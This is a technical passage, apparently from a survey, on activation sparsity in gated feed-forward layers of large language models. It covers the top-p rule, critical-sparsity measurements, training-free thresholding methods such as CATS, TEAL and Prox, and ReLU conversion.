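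Liu and colleagues do not claim to explain the shapes they found, but they note that multiplying a random Gaussian vector by an independent random Gaussian matrix gives a generalized Laplace distribution. They add that a real model's weights and activations are clearly not independent. Another reason to doubt that this is the main cause is that, with thousands of input coordinates, the generalized Laplace distribution is almost Gaussian, so it would describe the two scores before they are multiplied. Multiplying the two scores together is a more likely source of the sharp peak.

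### When a small coefficient counts as zero

Even a sharp peak near zero doesn't produce exact zeros, so a SwiGLU layer can only have functional sparsity, the share of coefficients that one can set to zero at a stated small loss of performance. Unlike exact sparsity, functional sparsity depends on how much loss one accepts, on which tasks, and on the rule for choosing which coefficients to remove.

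To measure the effect on a layer's output, Zhang and colleagues collected the set $D$ of units whose contribution is shorter than some threshold and compared their sum with the whole output:

$$\mathrm{CETT}(x) = \frac{\left\lVert \sum_{i \in D} m_i v_i \right\rVert}{\lVert \mathrm{FF}(x) \rVert}$$

CETT stands for "cumulative errors of tail truncation". In LLaMA-2 7B, dropping the roughly 70% of units with the smallest contributions gave a ratio of only 0.2, so these thousands of small terms do not add up to a large vector. The ratio would have been about $\sqrt{0.7} \approx 0.84$ if all contributions had been equally long and had pointed in unrelated directions.

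In an early test on a 2023 model, Zhang and colleagues dropped 70% of the units, and average performance on standard benchmarks fell by about 1%. Dropping 95% lowered it by over 5%. *Prox* reports a similar figure for more recent models, including the Qwen3 family. Keeping only the largest 30% of coefficients raised perplexity by less than 3% in most of the models it tested. That test is idealized, because the program has to compute every coefficient before selecting the largest.

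Zhang and colleagues found that in ReLU models, too, the share of negligible contributions was well above the share of exact zeros. Comparing a ReLU model's count of zeros with a gated model's functional sparsity is therefore misleading, because many of the ReLU model's nonzero coefficients may also be removable.

### The top-p rule

Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, made the broadest comparison of functional sparsity across models. They wanted a rule that would work on any model without extra training or calibration data. Their top-p rule keeps the smallest set of entries whose absolute values add up to at least a fraction $p$ of the total:

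$$\text{top-}p(v) = m_p \odot v, \qquad m_p = \arg\min_{m} \lVert m \rVert_0 \;\; \text{such that} \;\; \lVert m \odot v \rVert_1 \ge p\, \lVert v \rVert_1$$

Here $m$ is a mask of zeros and ones, $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, $\lVert m \rVert_0$ counts the ones in the mask, and $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values. In practice, one sorts the entries by absolute value and keeps the largest until the sum of their absolute values is large enough. The induced sparsity is the share of zeros in the mask.

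Take a layer with eight coefficients:

$$v = (0.2,\; -3.0,\; 0.05,\; 5.0,\; -0.5,\; 0.1,\; 1.0,\; -0.15)$$

The absolute values sum to 10. With $p = 0.85$, the kept entries must add up to at least 8.5. The two largest, 5.0 and −3.0, give 8.0, which is not enough, and adding 1.0 gives 9.0. The rule therefore keeps three entries:

$$\text{top-}0.85(v) = (0,\; -3.0,\; 0,\; 5.0,\; 0,\; 0,\; 1.0,\; 0)$$

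Five of the eight entries are now zero, so the sparsity is 62.5%. With $p = 0.98$, the rule would keep six entries, for a sparsity of 25%. The sparsity also depends on how concentrated the vector is. If all eight entries had an absolute value of 1.25, the total would still be 10, but it would take seven entries to reach 8.5.

Top-p keeps the −3.0 because it ranks entries by absolute value. It creates exact zeros in a layer that had none, but the layer can still subtract value vectors. Top-p therefore restores the sparsity that made ReLU layers suit the memory reading, but not the non-negative activations.

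### Critical sparsity in thirteen models

Szatkowski and colleagues define a model's critical sparsity as the highest sparsity at which it keeps at least 99% of its original performance. To find it, they tried a range of values for $p$, using the same value in every layer, and recorded the average sparsity and the accuracy on nine standard benchmarks of reasoning, reading and general knowledge. They did this separately for the coefficients, the gate activations, the linear scores and the layer's input. They tested Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

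The table gives their values for the pretrained models, in percent. The last column gives the average number of coefficients left per layer at critical sparsity, which is the number of units multiplied by the share of coefficients that remain.

| Model | Units per layer | Coefficients | Gate activations | Linear scores | Layer input | Coefficients left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 6,912 | 50.2 | 22.8 | 33.0 | 28.5 | 3,441 |
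| Gemma3-4B | 10,240 | 58.6 | 28.5 | 39.7 | 34.6 | 4,243 |
| Gemma3-12B | 15,360 | 69.5 | 42.1 | 42.0 | 43.0 | 4,691 |
| Gemma3-27B | 21,504 | 74.1 | 53.0 | 42.0 | 50.8 | 5,565 |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | 8,192 | 44.4 | 26.5 | 28.8 | 28.1 | 4,551 |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 8,192 | 49.6 | 25.5 | 37.1 | 35.9 | 4,130 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 14,336 | 51.9 | 28.0 | 30.5 | 37.3 | 6,897 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4,864 | 46.5 | 17.2 | 29.2 | 42.0 | 2,600 |
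| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8,960 | 50.5 | 25.9 | 35.5 | 40.1 | 4,436 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11,008 | 71.2 | 39.6 | 43.5 | 39.4 | 3,175 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18,944 | 61.0 | 37.3 | 43.1 | 47.9 | 7,392 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13,824 | 71.7 | 48.0 | 52.3 | 47.4 | 3,918 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 27,648 | 65.7 | 40.2 | 52.5 | 54.1 | 9,494 |

The coefficients tolerate the most zeros in every model. The gate activations, which many earlier methods used to decide what to skip, tolerate no more zeros overall than the layer's raw input. Szatkowski and colleagues suggest that gates might overtake inputs in models above about 30 billion parameters. The table offers little support for this, since the gates in the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, are 14 points behind the inputs.

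A small gate activation is a poor sign that a unit doesn't matter, because the linear score may be large. For example, a gate activation of −0.2 and a linear score of −8 give a coefficient of 1.6, but a rule based only on the gate would discard the unit. *Prox* makes the same objection to methods that rank units by either factor alone. If the gate weights alone were the key that determines whether an entry matches, the layer should be able to ignore any entry with a weak gate activation. The measurements better support treating the whole product as the strength of the match.

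The 51.9% for LLaMA3.1-8B is well below the 70% that Zhang and colleagues reported for LLaMA-2 7B at a similar loss, but the models, tasks and rules all differ. Zhang and colleagues ranked units by the length of their whole contribution, while top-p uses only the coefficients. Szatkowski and colleagues regard their own values as a lower bound, since a rule adjusted to each layer might remove more. But the choice of rule seems to matter little as long as it ranks by size. Keeping a fixed number of the largest entries gave nearly the same trade-off between sparsity and accuracy as top-p, as did versions of top-p that add up squares or square roots. A rule that keeps everything above a set fraction of the largest entry did worse in some cases.

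Very large outliers can distort any such rule. In Gemma3-27B, a few layers had unusually sparse gate activations at a given $p$, which Szatkowski and colleagues attribute to "massive activations", a few values so large that they make up most of the total. Rounding can then eliminate the small entries, so some zeros may appear even at $p = 1$.

### Model size, training and task

Larger models generally tolerate a larger share of zeros. In Gemma 3, critical sparsity for the coefficients rises steadily with model size, from 50.2% to 74.1%. The trend is less regular in Qwen, where the 3B model reaches 71.2% and the 7B model only 61.0%. Szatkowski and colleagues suggest this is because the Qwen models do not grow evenly in depth and width.

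Larger models have sparser layers in percentage terms, but they do not keep fewer coefficients. The pretrained Gemma models keep about 3,400 per layer at the smallest size and 5,600 at the largest, because the layers widen faster than the active share falls. Instruction tuning lowers the number in the larger Gemma models. The instruction-tuned 27B model has a critical sparsity of 84.1%, which leaves about 3,400 coefficients per layer, almost the same as in the instruction-tuned 1B model. Instruction tuning also raises critical sparsity by about ten points in LLaMA3.1-8B, but lowers it by eleven in Qwen2.5-3B.

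The number of zeros a model tolerates also varies by task. Models tend to tolerate more zeros on tasks where they are more accurate, but Szatkowski and colleagues found no clear trend. A threshold set on one collection of text may therefore remove too many activations for another use, and a single figure for a model's functional sparsity is an average over tasks that may need quite different numbers of units.

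To see whether larger models have more redundant activations, Szatkowski and colleagues calculated the effective rank, a measure of how many directions a set of activation vectors really spans. One stacks the vectors for a batch of tokens into a matrix, computes its singular values $\sigma_k$, and divides each by their sum to get shares $p_k$. The effective rank is then

$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big).$$

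The effective rank is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction, and $n$ if $n$ directions contribute equally. It fell relative to layer width as models grew, which fits larger models' greater tolerance for zeros. However, the gate activations tolerate far fewer zeros than the coefficients but had about the same effective rank.

The two measures can disagree. If every token produced a multiple of $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, the effective rank would be 1, but no coordinate would be small enough to drop. If each of four tokens activated a different single unit equally strongly, the effective rank would be 4, the maximum, and three-quarters of the entries would be zero. The memory view requires that few units matter for each token, as in the second example, and a low effective rank is not evidence of this.

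### Mixture-of-experts and diffusion models

Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer holds many small feed-forward networks and a router picks a few for each token. The router already makes such a layer sparse, but each expert is an ordinary gated layer with both small and large coefficients. Szatkowski and colleagues measured Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per token. The experts were about as sparse as dense models or sparser, and some were much sparser than others in the same layer. Their average sparsity varied little from task to task, unlike that of dense models. A smaller mixture, OLMoE-7B-A1B, was less sparse, but its sparsity was similarly stable across tasks.

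They also tested LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which starts from masked text and fills in the whole sequence over several passes instead of writing one token at a time. Its critical sparsity for the coefficients averaged 68.1%, ranging from 50.8% on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution, to 83.3% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. This average is well above the 51.9% for LLaMA3.1-8B, which has the same architecture, but the two averages cover different tasks. On three tasks used for both models, LLaDA's critical sparsity was only slightly higher. In most layers, the set of large coefficients changed too much between passes to be reused.

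### Thousands of units or a few keys

Even the higher estimates of functional sparsity leave thousands of active units per layer. Dropping 70% of the 14,336 units in a Llama-3-8B layer leaves about 4,300, and about 6,900 remain at the measured critical sparsity of LLaMA3.1-8B. Either number is too many for a person to read through to find out what a layer retrieved for one token. In T5-Base, by comparison, an average of 2.7% of units are nonzero, or about 80 per layer.

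T5-Base is an unusually favourable case, though. In the ReLU model where Geva and colleagues found their key-value memories, 10–50% of the 4,096 coefficients were nonzero on a typical token, or roughly 400 to 2,000 entries. The 4,300 to 6,900 units left in the gated layer are 30–48% of its total, within the same range. But there are still about 2 to 17 times as many entries to read, partly because the gated layer is wider. Accepting a loss of more than 1% would shorten the list. A ranked list could also be enough for the memory view, if the first few dozen entries explain most of what the layer does and the rest make small corrections.

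Shabalin and Piotrowski tested something close to this on Gemma 3 4B, keeping far fewer units than a 1% loss would allow. They recommend keeping roughly the 50 to 64 largest coefficients per layer. When they pruned the layers to their largest coefficients and changed nothing else, the model's predictions differed greatly from the original model's. The error in a layer's output was larger than the output's variance, so always predicting the average output would have been more accurate.

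They then trained a single linear map to correct each pruned output. The corrected model's predictions were closer to the original model's than those of a model with transcoders, although the error in the layer's output was still higher. The map sees only the pruned output, so the largest coefficients must already carry much of the information needed to predict the next token, though the later layers can't use it well without the correction.

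## Setting small activations to zero without retraining

Thresholding sets small activations to zero while a trained model runs, without changing its weights or activation function. In the memory view, this tests whether a layer still works without its small coefficients. The answer depends heavily on which number the threshold applies to.

### The error from dropping units

Let $D$ be the set of units that a method drops for one token. The output loses exactly what those units would have added, so the error is the vector

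$$e_D = \sum_{i \in D} m_i v_i .$$

Its squared length splits into two sums:

$$\lVert e_D \rVert^2 = \sum_{i \in D} m_i^2\, \lVert v_i \rVert^2 \;+ \sum_{\substack{i, j \in D \\ i \neq j}} m_i m_j\, (v_i \cdot v_j)$$

The sum over single units is never negative and grows with every unit dropped, but the sum over pairs can have either sign. The dropped contributions can therefore partly cancel or reinforce each other. Take two units with value vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$, both of length 1. If both coefficients are 0.5, the lost vector is $(0.9, 0.3)$, with length 0.95. If the second coefficient is −0.5, the lost vector is $(0.1, -0.3)$, with length 0.32. With perpendicular value vectors, the length would be 0.71 in both cases.

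When two units are dropped from a ReLU layer, their errors cancel only if their value vectors point in broadly opposite directions. In a gated layer, coefficients can be negative, so the errors also cancel when the value vectors are similar and the coefficients have opposite signs. If the signs are effectively random, the cross terms between pairs of units in the squared error average to zero, leaving only the sum of the units' individual squared errors.

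The size of each contribution to that sum depends on the length of the value vector as much as on the coefficient, so a rule that uses only coefficients can drop the larger of two contributions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk but report that ranking activations by size works. Kim, Durvasula and Vijaykumar (2026), in *Activation Sparsity with Weight Approximation for Faster LLM Decoding on Offloaded Weights*, define the ideal choice as the subset of units whose removal gives the smallest total error. But they also rank by activation size, which they call good in practice though not optimal. They also describe WINA, a method that scores each activation by its size and the length of the weight column it multiplies.

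### Thresholding the linear score or the gate activation

*SGA-Sparse* (2026) points out that the coefficient, the obvious number to threshold, is available only after a program has multiplied the input by both the gate matrix and the up matrix. Thresholding it therefore saves work only on the value vectors, so practical methods use a signal that is available earlier.

In *COUNTDOWN*, Cheon and Kang (2025) hypothesize that a layer's sparsity lies in the weighted sum of value vectors, whereas earlier methods had concentrated on the gate. Their simpler variant computes every unit's linear score $l$ and keeps the units with a large $|l|$. It then computes gates and adds value vectors for those units only. Another variant trains a small predictor for each layer to estimate the coefficients, but according to *Prox* the simpler one scores higher in practice.

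In *CATS*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of selecting units by one of their two factors, using the gate. CATS keeps a unit if $|\mathrm{SiLU}(g)| \ge t$ and skips the up weights and value vectors of the others. To set $t$, they ran 500 text samples through the model and took a percentile of the gate activations' absolute values in each layer, for example the 70th percentile to drop 70% of units. On Mistral-7B, the average over eight benchmarks fell from 69.9% to 68.9% with half the units dropped, to 67.1% with 70% dropped, and to 43.7% with 90% dropped. Llama-2-7B lost somewhat more than Mistral-7B at 50% and 70%, but less at 90%.

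*Prox* later compared these methods with Liu and colleagues' method, TEAL, and with its own method on ten models from the Qwen, Mistral, Ministral, Llama and Gemma families. It applied every method to the feed-forward layers only. The table shows results averaged over the ten models. Each model's score is an average over six benchmarks, and the unmodified models average 71.6.

| Computation saved | Units dropped by CATS and COUNTDOWN | Units dropped by Prox | CATS | COUNTDOWN | TEAL | Prox |
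|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 62% | 59.2 | 68.6 | 70.3 | 71.1 |
| 50% | 75% | 70% | 46.4 | 64.8 | 68.7 | 69.9 |
| 60% | 90% | 70% | 30.7 | 50.1 | 66.4 | 68.8 |
| 70% | – | 77% | – | – | 57.4 | 65.2 |

CATS and COUNTDOWN always compute one of the three matrices in full, so dropping 60% of the units saves only 40% of the work. This is partly why their scores fall so sharply in the lower rows. To save 60% of the work, they have to drop 90% of the units, and CATS then scores little better than random guessing, which would give about 25.

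The top row is more useful for interpretation, because all three methods that choose units drop about the same share of them. Selecting by gate activation loses 12 points, by linear score 3, and by an estimate of the whole coefficient less than one. COUNTDOWN also beats CATS in all 30 comparisons that *Prox* ran between them, across models and levels of saving. *FloE* (2025), which thresholds activations inside the experts of mixture-of-experts models, likewise found the linear score a better signal than the gate activation at equal sparsity.

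These comparisons add to the evidence from critical sparsity against treating the gate weights alone as the key of a memory entry.

### Thresholding an estimated coefficient

*Prox* works in two stages. It first drops the small entries of the layer's input and multiplies the rest by compressed 4-bit copies of the gate and up weights. This gives rough scores $\tilde g_i$ and $\tilde l_i$ for every unit, and the method keeps a unit if

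$$|\tilde m_i| = |\mathrm{SiLU}(\tilde g_i)\, \tilde l_i| \ge t .$$

It then discards the estimates and computes the kept units exactly with the original weights. The thresholds come from ten sequences of 2,048 tokens of instruction text. *Prox* sets them layer by layer, with the earlier layers already thresholded, so each threshold reflects the errors that reach its layer.

A rough estimate is enough because the method needs only the ranking of the units. Suppose the inputs follow a Gaussian, the weights are random, and the method drops the smallest fraction $p$ of the inputs. If $z$ is the cut-off in standard deviations and $\phi$ is the standard normal density, the remaining inputs keep a share

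$$q = 1 - p + 2 z\, \phi(z)$$

of the total squared size. For $p = 0.7$, $q$ is about 0.78. The relative error of a score is then $\sqrt{1 - q} \approx 0.47$, which is large, but its correlation with the exact score is $\sqrt{q} \approx 0.88$. In a layer of Qwen3-8B, the units chosen by the estimate overlapped by 82% with those chosen by the exact coefficients.

The kept coefficients do need accurate values. When *Prox* used the estimates themselves in the sum, the score of Qwen3-8B at a 70% saving fell from 68.6 to 44.3. A fixed threshold did better than keeping a fixed number of units for every token, by an average of 1.8 points on two Qwen3 models. With the threshold, the share of units dropped in a layer ranged from 64% at the tenth percentile of tokens to 81% at the ninetieth, so the layer kept about twice as many units for some tokens as for others. A list of the retrieved entries may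 therefore vary in length from token to token.

Thresholding the inputs comes from TEAL, in which Liu and colleagues set an activation to zero wherever $|x_i| \le t$. They applied this to the input of every weight matrix in the attention and feed-forward layers. For the gate and up matrices, this removes coordinates of the residual stream, which changes every unit's scores but drops no units. The threshold drops units only at the last matrix, whose inputs are the coefficients.

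Each threshold was the value below which the desired share of activations fell on generic text. A greedy search divided the sparsity among the seven matrices of each transformer block. It repeatedly raised the sparsity of whichever matrix would add the least error to the block's output, until the block reached its target. On Llama-3-8B, perplexity rose from 5.87 to 6.21 at 40% sparsity, 6.67 at 50% and 9.06 at 65%. The average score over six benchmarks fell from 68.1 to 66.2, 63.4 and 52.6 at the same levels. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the average fell by only about two points at 50%.

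TEAL's search usually assigned the most sparsity to the matrix of value vectors and the least to the up matrix, which is consistent with the coefficients' sharp peak at zero. But TEAL's total loss is a poor measure of how much the dropped units matter, because it also includes errors in the scores of the units that remain.

### Approximating or correcting what is dropped

Kim and colleagues observed that quality falls quickly beyond a certain sparsity, and concluded that the weights corresponding to small activations matter collectively. With TEAL on Llama-3.1-8B, dropping 40% of the weight columns raised perplexity by less than 8%, but dropping 70% raised it sharply.

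Their method, SpAx, therefore sorts activations into three groups by size. It uses the original weights for the largest, reads a compressed copy of the weights for the middle group, and omits the weights for the smallest. In the matrix of value vectors, replacing $v_i$ with a compressed copy $\hat v_i$ causes an error of length

$$|m_i|\, \lVert v_i - \hat v_i \rVert ,$$

so a small coefficient also shrinks the error in its value vector. Omission is the special case $\hat v_i = 0$. The copies use about two bits per weight, and a search on calibration text chooses the size of each group to minimize the error in the matrix's output.

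Kim and colleagues tested SpAx with the models' weights stored outside the graphics card's memory, so fetching them took most of the time. With 16-bit weights in the computer's main memory and a rise in perplexity of at most 10%, SpAx generated text 3.86 times as fast as the unmodified model, compared with 1.94 times for TEAL. Roughly approximating the middle group's contribution is evidently much better than dropping it. A list of only the largest entries would leave out this contribution, which the model uses but doesn't need precisely.

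Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resting Neurons, Active Insights*, try a much simpler repair. They add to each thresholded matrix a learned vector $\alpha$ that is the same for every token, which they call spontaneous neurons by analogy with the baseline firing of biological ones. At the matrix of value vectors, the output becomes

$$\sum_{i \notin D} m_i v_i + \sum_i \alpha_i v_i .$$

The second sum never changes, so it can become a constant term in the layer with no extra computation. Only these vectors are trained, to bring the thresholded model's predictions close to the full model's.

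A constant can correct only the mean of the dropping error $e_D$ over tokens, not the variation around it. That mean would be the best constant if the goal were to minimize the squared error, but Xu and colleagues' training objective also gives more weight to directions in which a small change alters the predictions a lot. The length of $e_D$ does not reflect this weighting.

Even so, adding the constant lowers perplexity noticeably. Llama-3-8B had a perplexity of 6.75 without thresholding, 8.34 with TEAL at 50% sparsity, and 7.83 with the corrected version. Across Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B at 50% and 60% sparsity, the correction undid between about 27% and 64% of the rise in perplexity. At 25% sparsity, where thresholding had raised perplexity only a little, the correction made two of the three models slightly worse. Correction vectors trained on a different text collection still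 lowered Llama-3-8B's perplexity to 7.95, so the improvement did not come only from fitting the test text.

Some of the damage from dropping small coefficients seems to come from losing a constant offset that they happened to supply. This fits easily with the memory view, because a contribution that is the same on every token is not retrieval in any useful sense. The experiment also thresholded attention, so it is uncertain how much of this damage arises in the feed-forward layers.

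### What thresholds do to the sign cases

All of these rules use absolute values, but they treat the four sign cases differently. The table applies four thresholds to the units from the earlier hand calculation. The thresholds are chosen to show the contrast, and only 0.15 comes from the papers.

| Gate score | Linear score | Coefficient | Size of coefficient ≥ 2 | Size of gate activation ≥ 0.15 | Size of gate activation ≥ 0.3 | Size of linear score ≥ 3.5 |
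|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.28 | kept | kept | kept | dropped |
| 2 | −3 | −5.28 | kept | kept | kept | dropped |
| −1 | 4 | −1.08 | dropped | kept | dropped | kept |
| −1 | −4 | 1.08 | dropped | kept | dropped | kept |

A threshold on the size of the coefficient, like the top-p rule, keeps both positive and negative coefficients. It can also keep units with a negative gate score, but their gate activation never exceeds about 0.278 in size, so they need a linear score of at least about $3.6\,t$ in size to pass a threshold of $t$. A threshold on the linear score does not depend on the gate, and in this example it keeps the two weakest contributions and drops the two strongest.

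Once a threshold on the gate activation exceeds 0.278, it removes every unit with a negative gate score, which eliminates two of the four sign cases. Units with a positive gate score and a negative linear score can still survive, and their negative coefficients let the layer subtract value vectors.

CATS as Lee and colleagues ran it generally keeps some negative gate scores. They give a threshold of about 0.15 for 70% sparsity. Solving $|\mathrm{SiLU}(g)| = 0.15$ shows that this keeps gate scores above about 0.27 and those between about −2.91 and −0.37. It therefore keeps moderately negative scores and removes strongly negative ones, where SiLU is close to zero. At 50% sparsity the threshold is lower, so a wider band of negative scores survives. At 90% the threshold must be higher, and it passes 0.278, which removes all negative scores, in any layer where more than a tenth of the gate activations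 are larger than that. Thresholds also differ between layers, so some layers may lose all their negative gate scores at 70% as well.

The small loss that CATS reports at 50% and 70% sparsity is therefore no evidence that the model can do without negative gate scores. A direct test would set those scores to zero and leave the small positive ones unchanged.

TEAL's input threshold changes the two scores before the model multiplies them, which can flip the sign of a score near zero. In the Gaussian approximation above, with 70% of inputs dropped, exact and approximate scores have a correlation of 0.88. This implies that about 15% of scores change sign, most of them small. *Prox* avoids these sign changes for the units it keeps, because it recomputes their scores from the full input.

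### Whether a dropped unit plays no part in retrieval

A model can perform well without units that were retrieving something, because several units can supply the same content. Suppose one unit promotes "Paris" with a coefficient of 3 and another with the same value vector has a coefficient of 0.5. Setting the second to zero removes a seventh of their combined push towards "Paris", but the answer stays the same if no other token comes close. On a less familiar question, where the right token leads by a smaller margin, losing the same 0.5 could change the answer.

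Average losses can hide such cases. A 3% rise in perplexity adds about 0.03 to the average log loss per token. Thresholding would have the same effect if it cut the probability of the correct token from 0.5 to 0.025 on one token in a hundred and left every other token unchanged. A model could therefore lose many rare facts with only a small rise in perplexity.

Liu and colleagues found that thresholding hurts much more on the first few tokens of a text, which they attribute to the unusually large share of attention these tokens receive. They therefore thresholded only the second half of each text in their perplexity tests. When Xu and colleagues thresholded every token, TEAL at 50% sparsity raised Llama-3-8B's perplexity by 24%, compared with 14% in the original paper, though the two evaluations may also differ in other ways.

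Benchmark averages can be even less sensitive than perplexity. With *Prox* at a 60% saving, the perplexity of Gemma-3-12B on Wikipedia text rose from 7.4 to 946, while its benchmark average fell only from 77.9 to 77.5. A multiple-choice test requires only that the right option score higher than a few wrong ones, and a model can apparently do this even when it predicts ordinary text very badly. Estimates of critical sparsity have the same weakness because they are based on benchmark accuracy.

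Results for individual tasks are more informative, so the table shows the change in accuracy on each task, in percentage points, when CATS dropped 70% of units without retraining.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | school science | −5.9 | −6.2 | −4.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | harder school science | −3.4 | −5.4 | −3.4 |
| SciQ | science exam questions | −3.0 | −3.8 | −1.5 |
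| OpenBookQA | elementary science facts | −3.4 | −2.0 | −1.6 |
| BoolQ | yes-or-no questions on a passage | −3.4 | −11.8 | −6.4 |
| WinoGrande | pronoun resolution | −2.3 | −2.1 | −2.8 |
| PIQA | physical common sense | −0.7 | −2.2 | −0.4 |
| HellaSwag | likely continuations | −0.7 | −2.2 | −0.2 |
| Average | | −2.9 | −4.5 | −2.5 |

In all three models, scores fell more on both ARC tests than on PIQA and HellaSwag. In both Llama models, they fell most on BoolQ, which includes a passage with each question, so the model doesn't have to recall the answer. If thresholding harmed recall of stored facts more than judgments of general plausibility, that would help explain the ARC results but wouldn't readily explain the BoolQ results. Difficulty or sensitivity to exact wording could explain the differences equally well.

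School science is also a weak test of rare knowledge, since its facts appear often in training text. In the benchmark averages that Liu and colleagues and *Prox* report, only GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, requires the model to write its own answer. A better test would ask for facts without offering options, group them by how often they occur in the training data, and check whether the model starts getting the rare ones wrong at lower thresholds. Restoring the dropped units a few at a time for the failed questions would then show whether particular small coefficients had supplied the missing facts.

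## Replacing the activation function with ReLU

Unlike thresholding, ReLU conversion changes a model's trained weights, because replacing the smooth function with ReLU damages the model and a developer has to repair it with further training. The conversion restores exact zeros, but whether it also removes negative coefficients depends on where the developer puts the ReLU.

### What the swap does to one unit

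If ReLU replaces SiLU in the gate, the gate activation changes by

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(g) - \mathrm{SiLU}(g) = \frac{|g|}{1 + e^{|g|}} .$$

This difference is the same for $g$ and $-g$, is never negative, and peaks at about 0.278. At a gate score of −1, the activation rises from −0.269 to 0, and at a gate score of 1 it rises from 0.731 to 1. The swap therefore removes the small negative gate activations and enlarges the positive activations by the same amounts, so the damage before retraining can't all come from losing the negative ones.

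Multiplying the change in the activation function's output by the linear score gives the change in the coefficient. The four units from the earlier hand calculation had coefficients of 5.28, −5.28, −1.08 and 1.08, and with a ReLU gate these become 6, −6, 0 and 0. The last two units now contribute nothing, but the second still subtracts its value vector, slightly more strongly than before.

### The first large conversions

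Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *ReLU Strikes Back*, first tested whether the choice of activation function matters. They trained 1.3-billion-parameter OPT models from scratch on 100 billion tokens with functions of the form $z\,\sigma(\beta z)$. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives SiLU, $\beta = 1.7$ approximates GELU, and the function approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows. Accuracy was very similar across these functions, while sparsity increased with $\beta$. However, OPT has no gates, and Shazeer had already found that smooth functions bring no benefit without a gate. The experiment therefore does not show what a gated model loses by switching to ReLU.

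Mirzadeh and colleagues then converted models that other developers had trained with smooth activation functions, in two stages. The first stage replaces the activation function in the feed-forward layer, which is GELU in Falcon 7B and SiLU in the first Llama 7B, with ReLU. The second stage adds ReLUs after the normalization layers, so that the inputs to the attention and feed-forward layers also contain zeros. They trained the models on 30 billion tokens of web text for the first stage and 50 billion for the second, which they estimate to be 3–5% of Llama's original training.

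| Model | Zeros among coefficients | Operations per token (billions) | Average accuracy, nine tasks | TriviaQA | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B, original | 1% | 6.6 | 66.8 | 40.4 | 74.5 |
| Falcon 7B, stage 1 | 94% | 4.1 | 65.2 | 40.5 | 69.2 |
| Falcon 7B, stage 2 | 95% | 2.2 | 64.8 | 40.4 | 67.6 |
| Llama 7B, original | 0% | 6.6 | 68.4 | 49.9 | 73.1 |
| Llama 7B, stage 1 | 62% | 4.8 | 67.1 | 49.6 | 71.5 |
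| Llama 7B, stage 2 | 65% | 2.9 | 66.4 | 48.5 | 70.7 |

The second stage hardly changes the share of zero coefficients. Like TEAL's input threshold, it removes coordinates of the layer's input, which saves computation but doesn't reduce the number of units that contribute to the output.

TriviaQA, which asks factual questions, helps test whether small activations carry rare facts. The first stage left both models' TriviaQA scores almost unchanged, while scores on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, fell by 5.3 points in Falcon and 1.6 in Llama. The models evidently could keep elsewhere or relearn any trivia that the small activations held. The original models may still have stored facts there, because 30 billion tokens of training could have moved those facts into other units.

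With ReLU, both Falcon and Llama have sparse coefficients. Falcon's are also never negative, as in the layers that Geva and colleagues studied, because its layers have no gates. Llama's layers are gated, so its coefficients can still be negative.

The difference between 94% and 62% has another cause. Mirzadeh and colleagues plotted the scores that enter the activation function and found that many more of Llama's were above zero. These distributions barely changed during the further training, so one can predict a converted model's share of zeros by counting the negative scores in the original. By the same reasoning, about 60% of the gate scores in the original Llama were negative.

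### Shifts, penalties and raised thresholds

Since the distribution does not shift, Mirzadeh and colleagues tried moving the cut-off. Their shifted ReLU computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(g - b)$ for a constant $b$. They calculated from Llama's distribution that $b = 1$ would set 95% of the scores to zero. They report sparsity of up to 90% and, after further training, about the same accuracy as with ordinary ReLU.

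Song, Han and colleagues (2024), in *ProSparse*, could not reproduce sparsity near 95% with this method. They instead converted Llama 2 and MiniCPM-1B, a small model, in three steps:

1. They replaced the gate's activation function with ReLU and continued training.
2. They added a penalty on the size of the coefficients to the training loss and increased its weight over several stages.
3. They raised the threshold of the ReLU slightly above zero.

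With $m^{(k)}$ for the vector of coefficients in layer $k$, the training loss in the second step is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda \sum_{k} \lVert m^{(k)} \rVert_1 ,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary language-modelling loss. The weight $\lambda$ starts at a small constant and then rises along smooth sine curves, which gives the model time to adapt.

The penalty creates zeros through the gate. With a ReLU gate, the absolute value of a coefficient is $\max(0, g)\,|l|$, where $g$ is the gate score and $l$ is the linear score. When $g$ is positive, the penalty pushes it down until it crosses zero, where ReLU makes the coefficient exactly zero. The penalty also shrinks $l$ towards zero from either side, but that branch has no ReLU to make it exactly zero. Because the penalty uses absolute values, it penalizes adding and subtracting a value vector equally.

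The third step uses a function that outputs the gate score $g$ if $g \ge t$, where $t$ is the cut-off, and zero otherwise. Unlike shifted ReLU, it doesn't reduce the scores that reach the cut-off. With a gate score of 2, a linear score of 3 and a cut-off of 1, it gives a coefficient of 6, while shifted ReLU gives 3.

An existing public conversion of Llama-2-7B that only replaced the activation function reached 67.0% zeros. ProSparse reached 88.1% with the penalty and 89.3% after the threshold was also raised. The average benchmark score was 38.5, compared with 38.0 for the original model. The 13B version reached 88.8% zeros and scored 44.9, up from 44.1, and MiniCPM-1B reached 87.9% and scored 44.7, up from 44.4.

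These averages don't isolate the effect of sparsity, because the further training also included instruction data. In the 7B model, the code generation score rose from 16.4 to 19.4 and the commonsense reasoning score fell from 69.6 to 66.3. The new data could have improved code generation while the conversion damaged commonsense reasoning.

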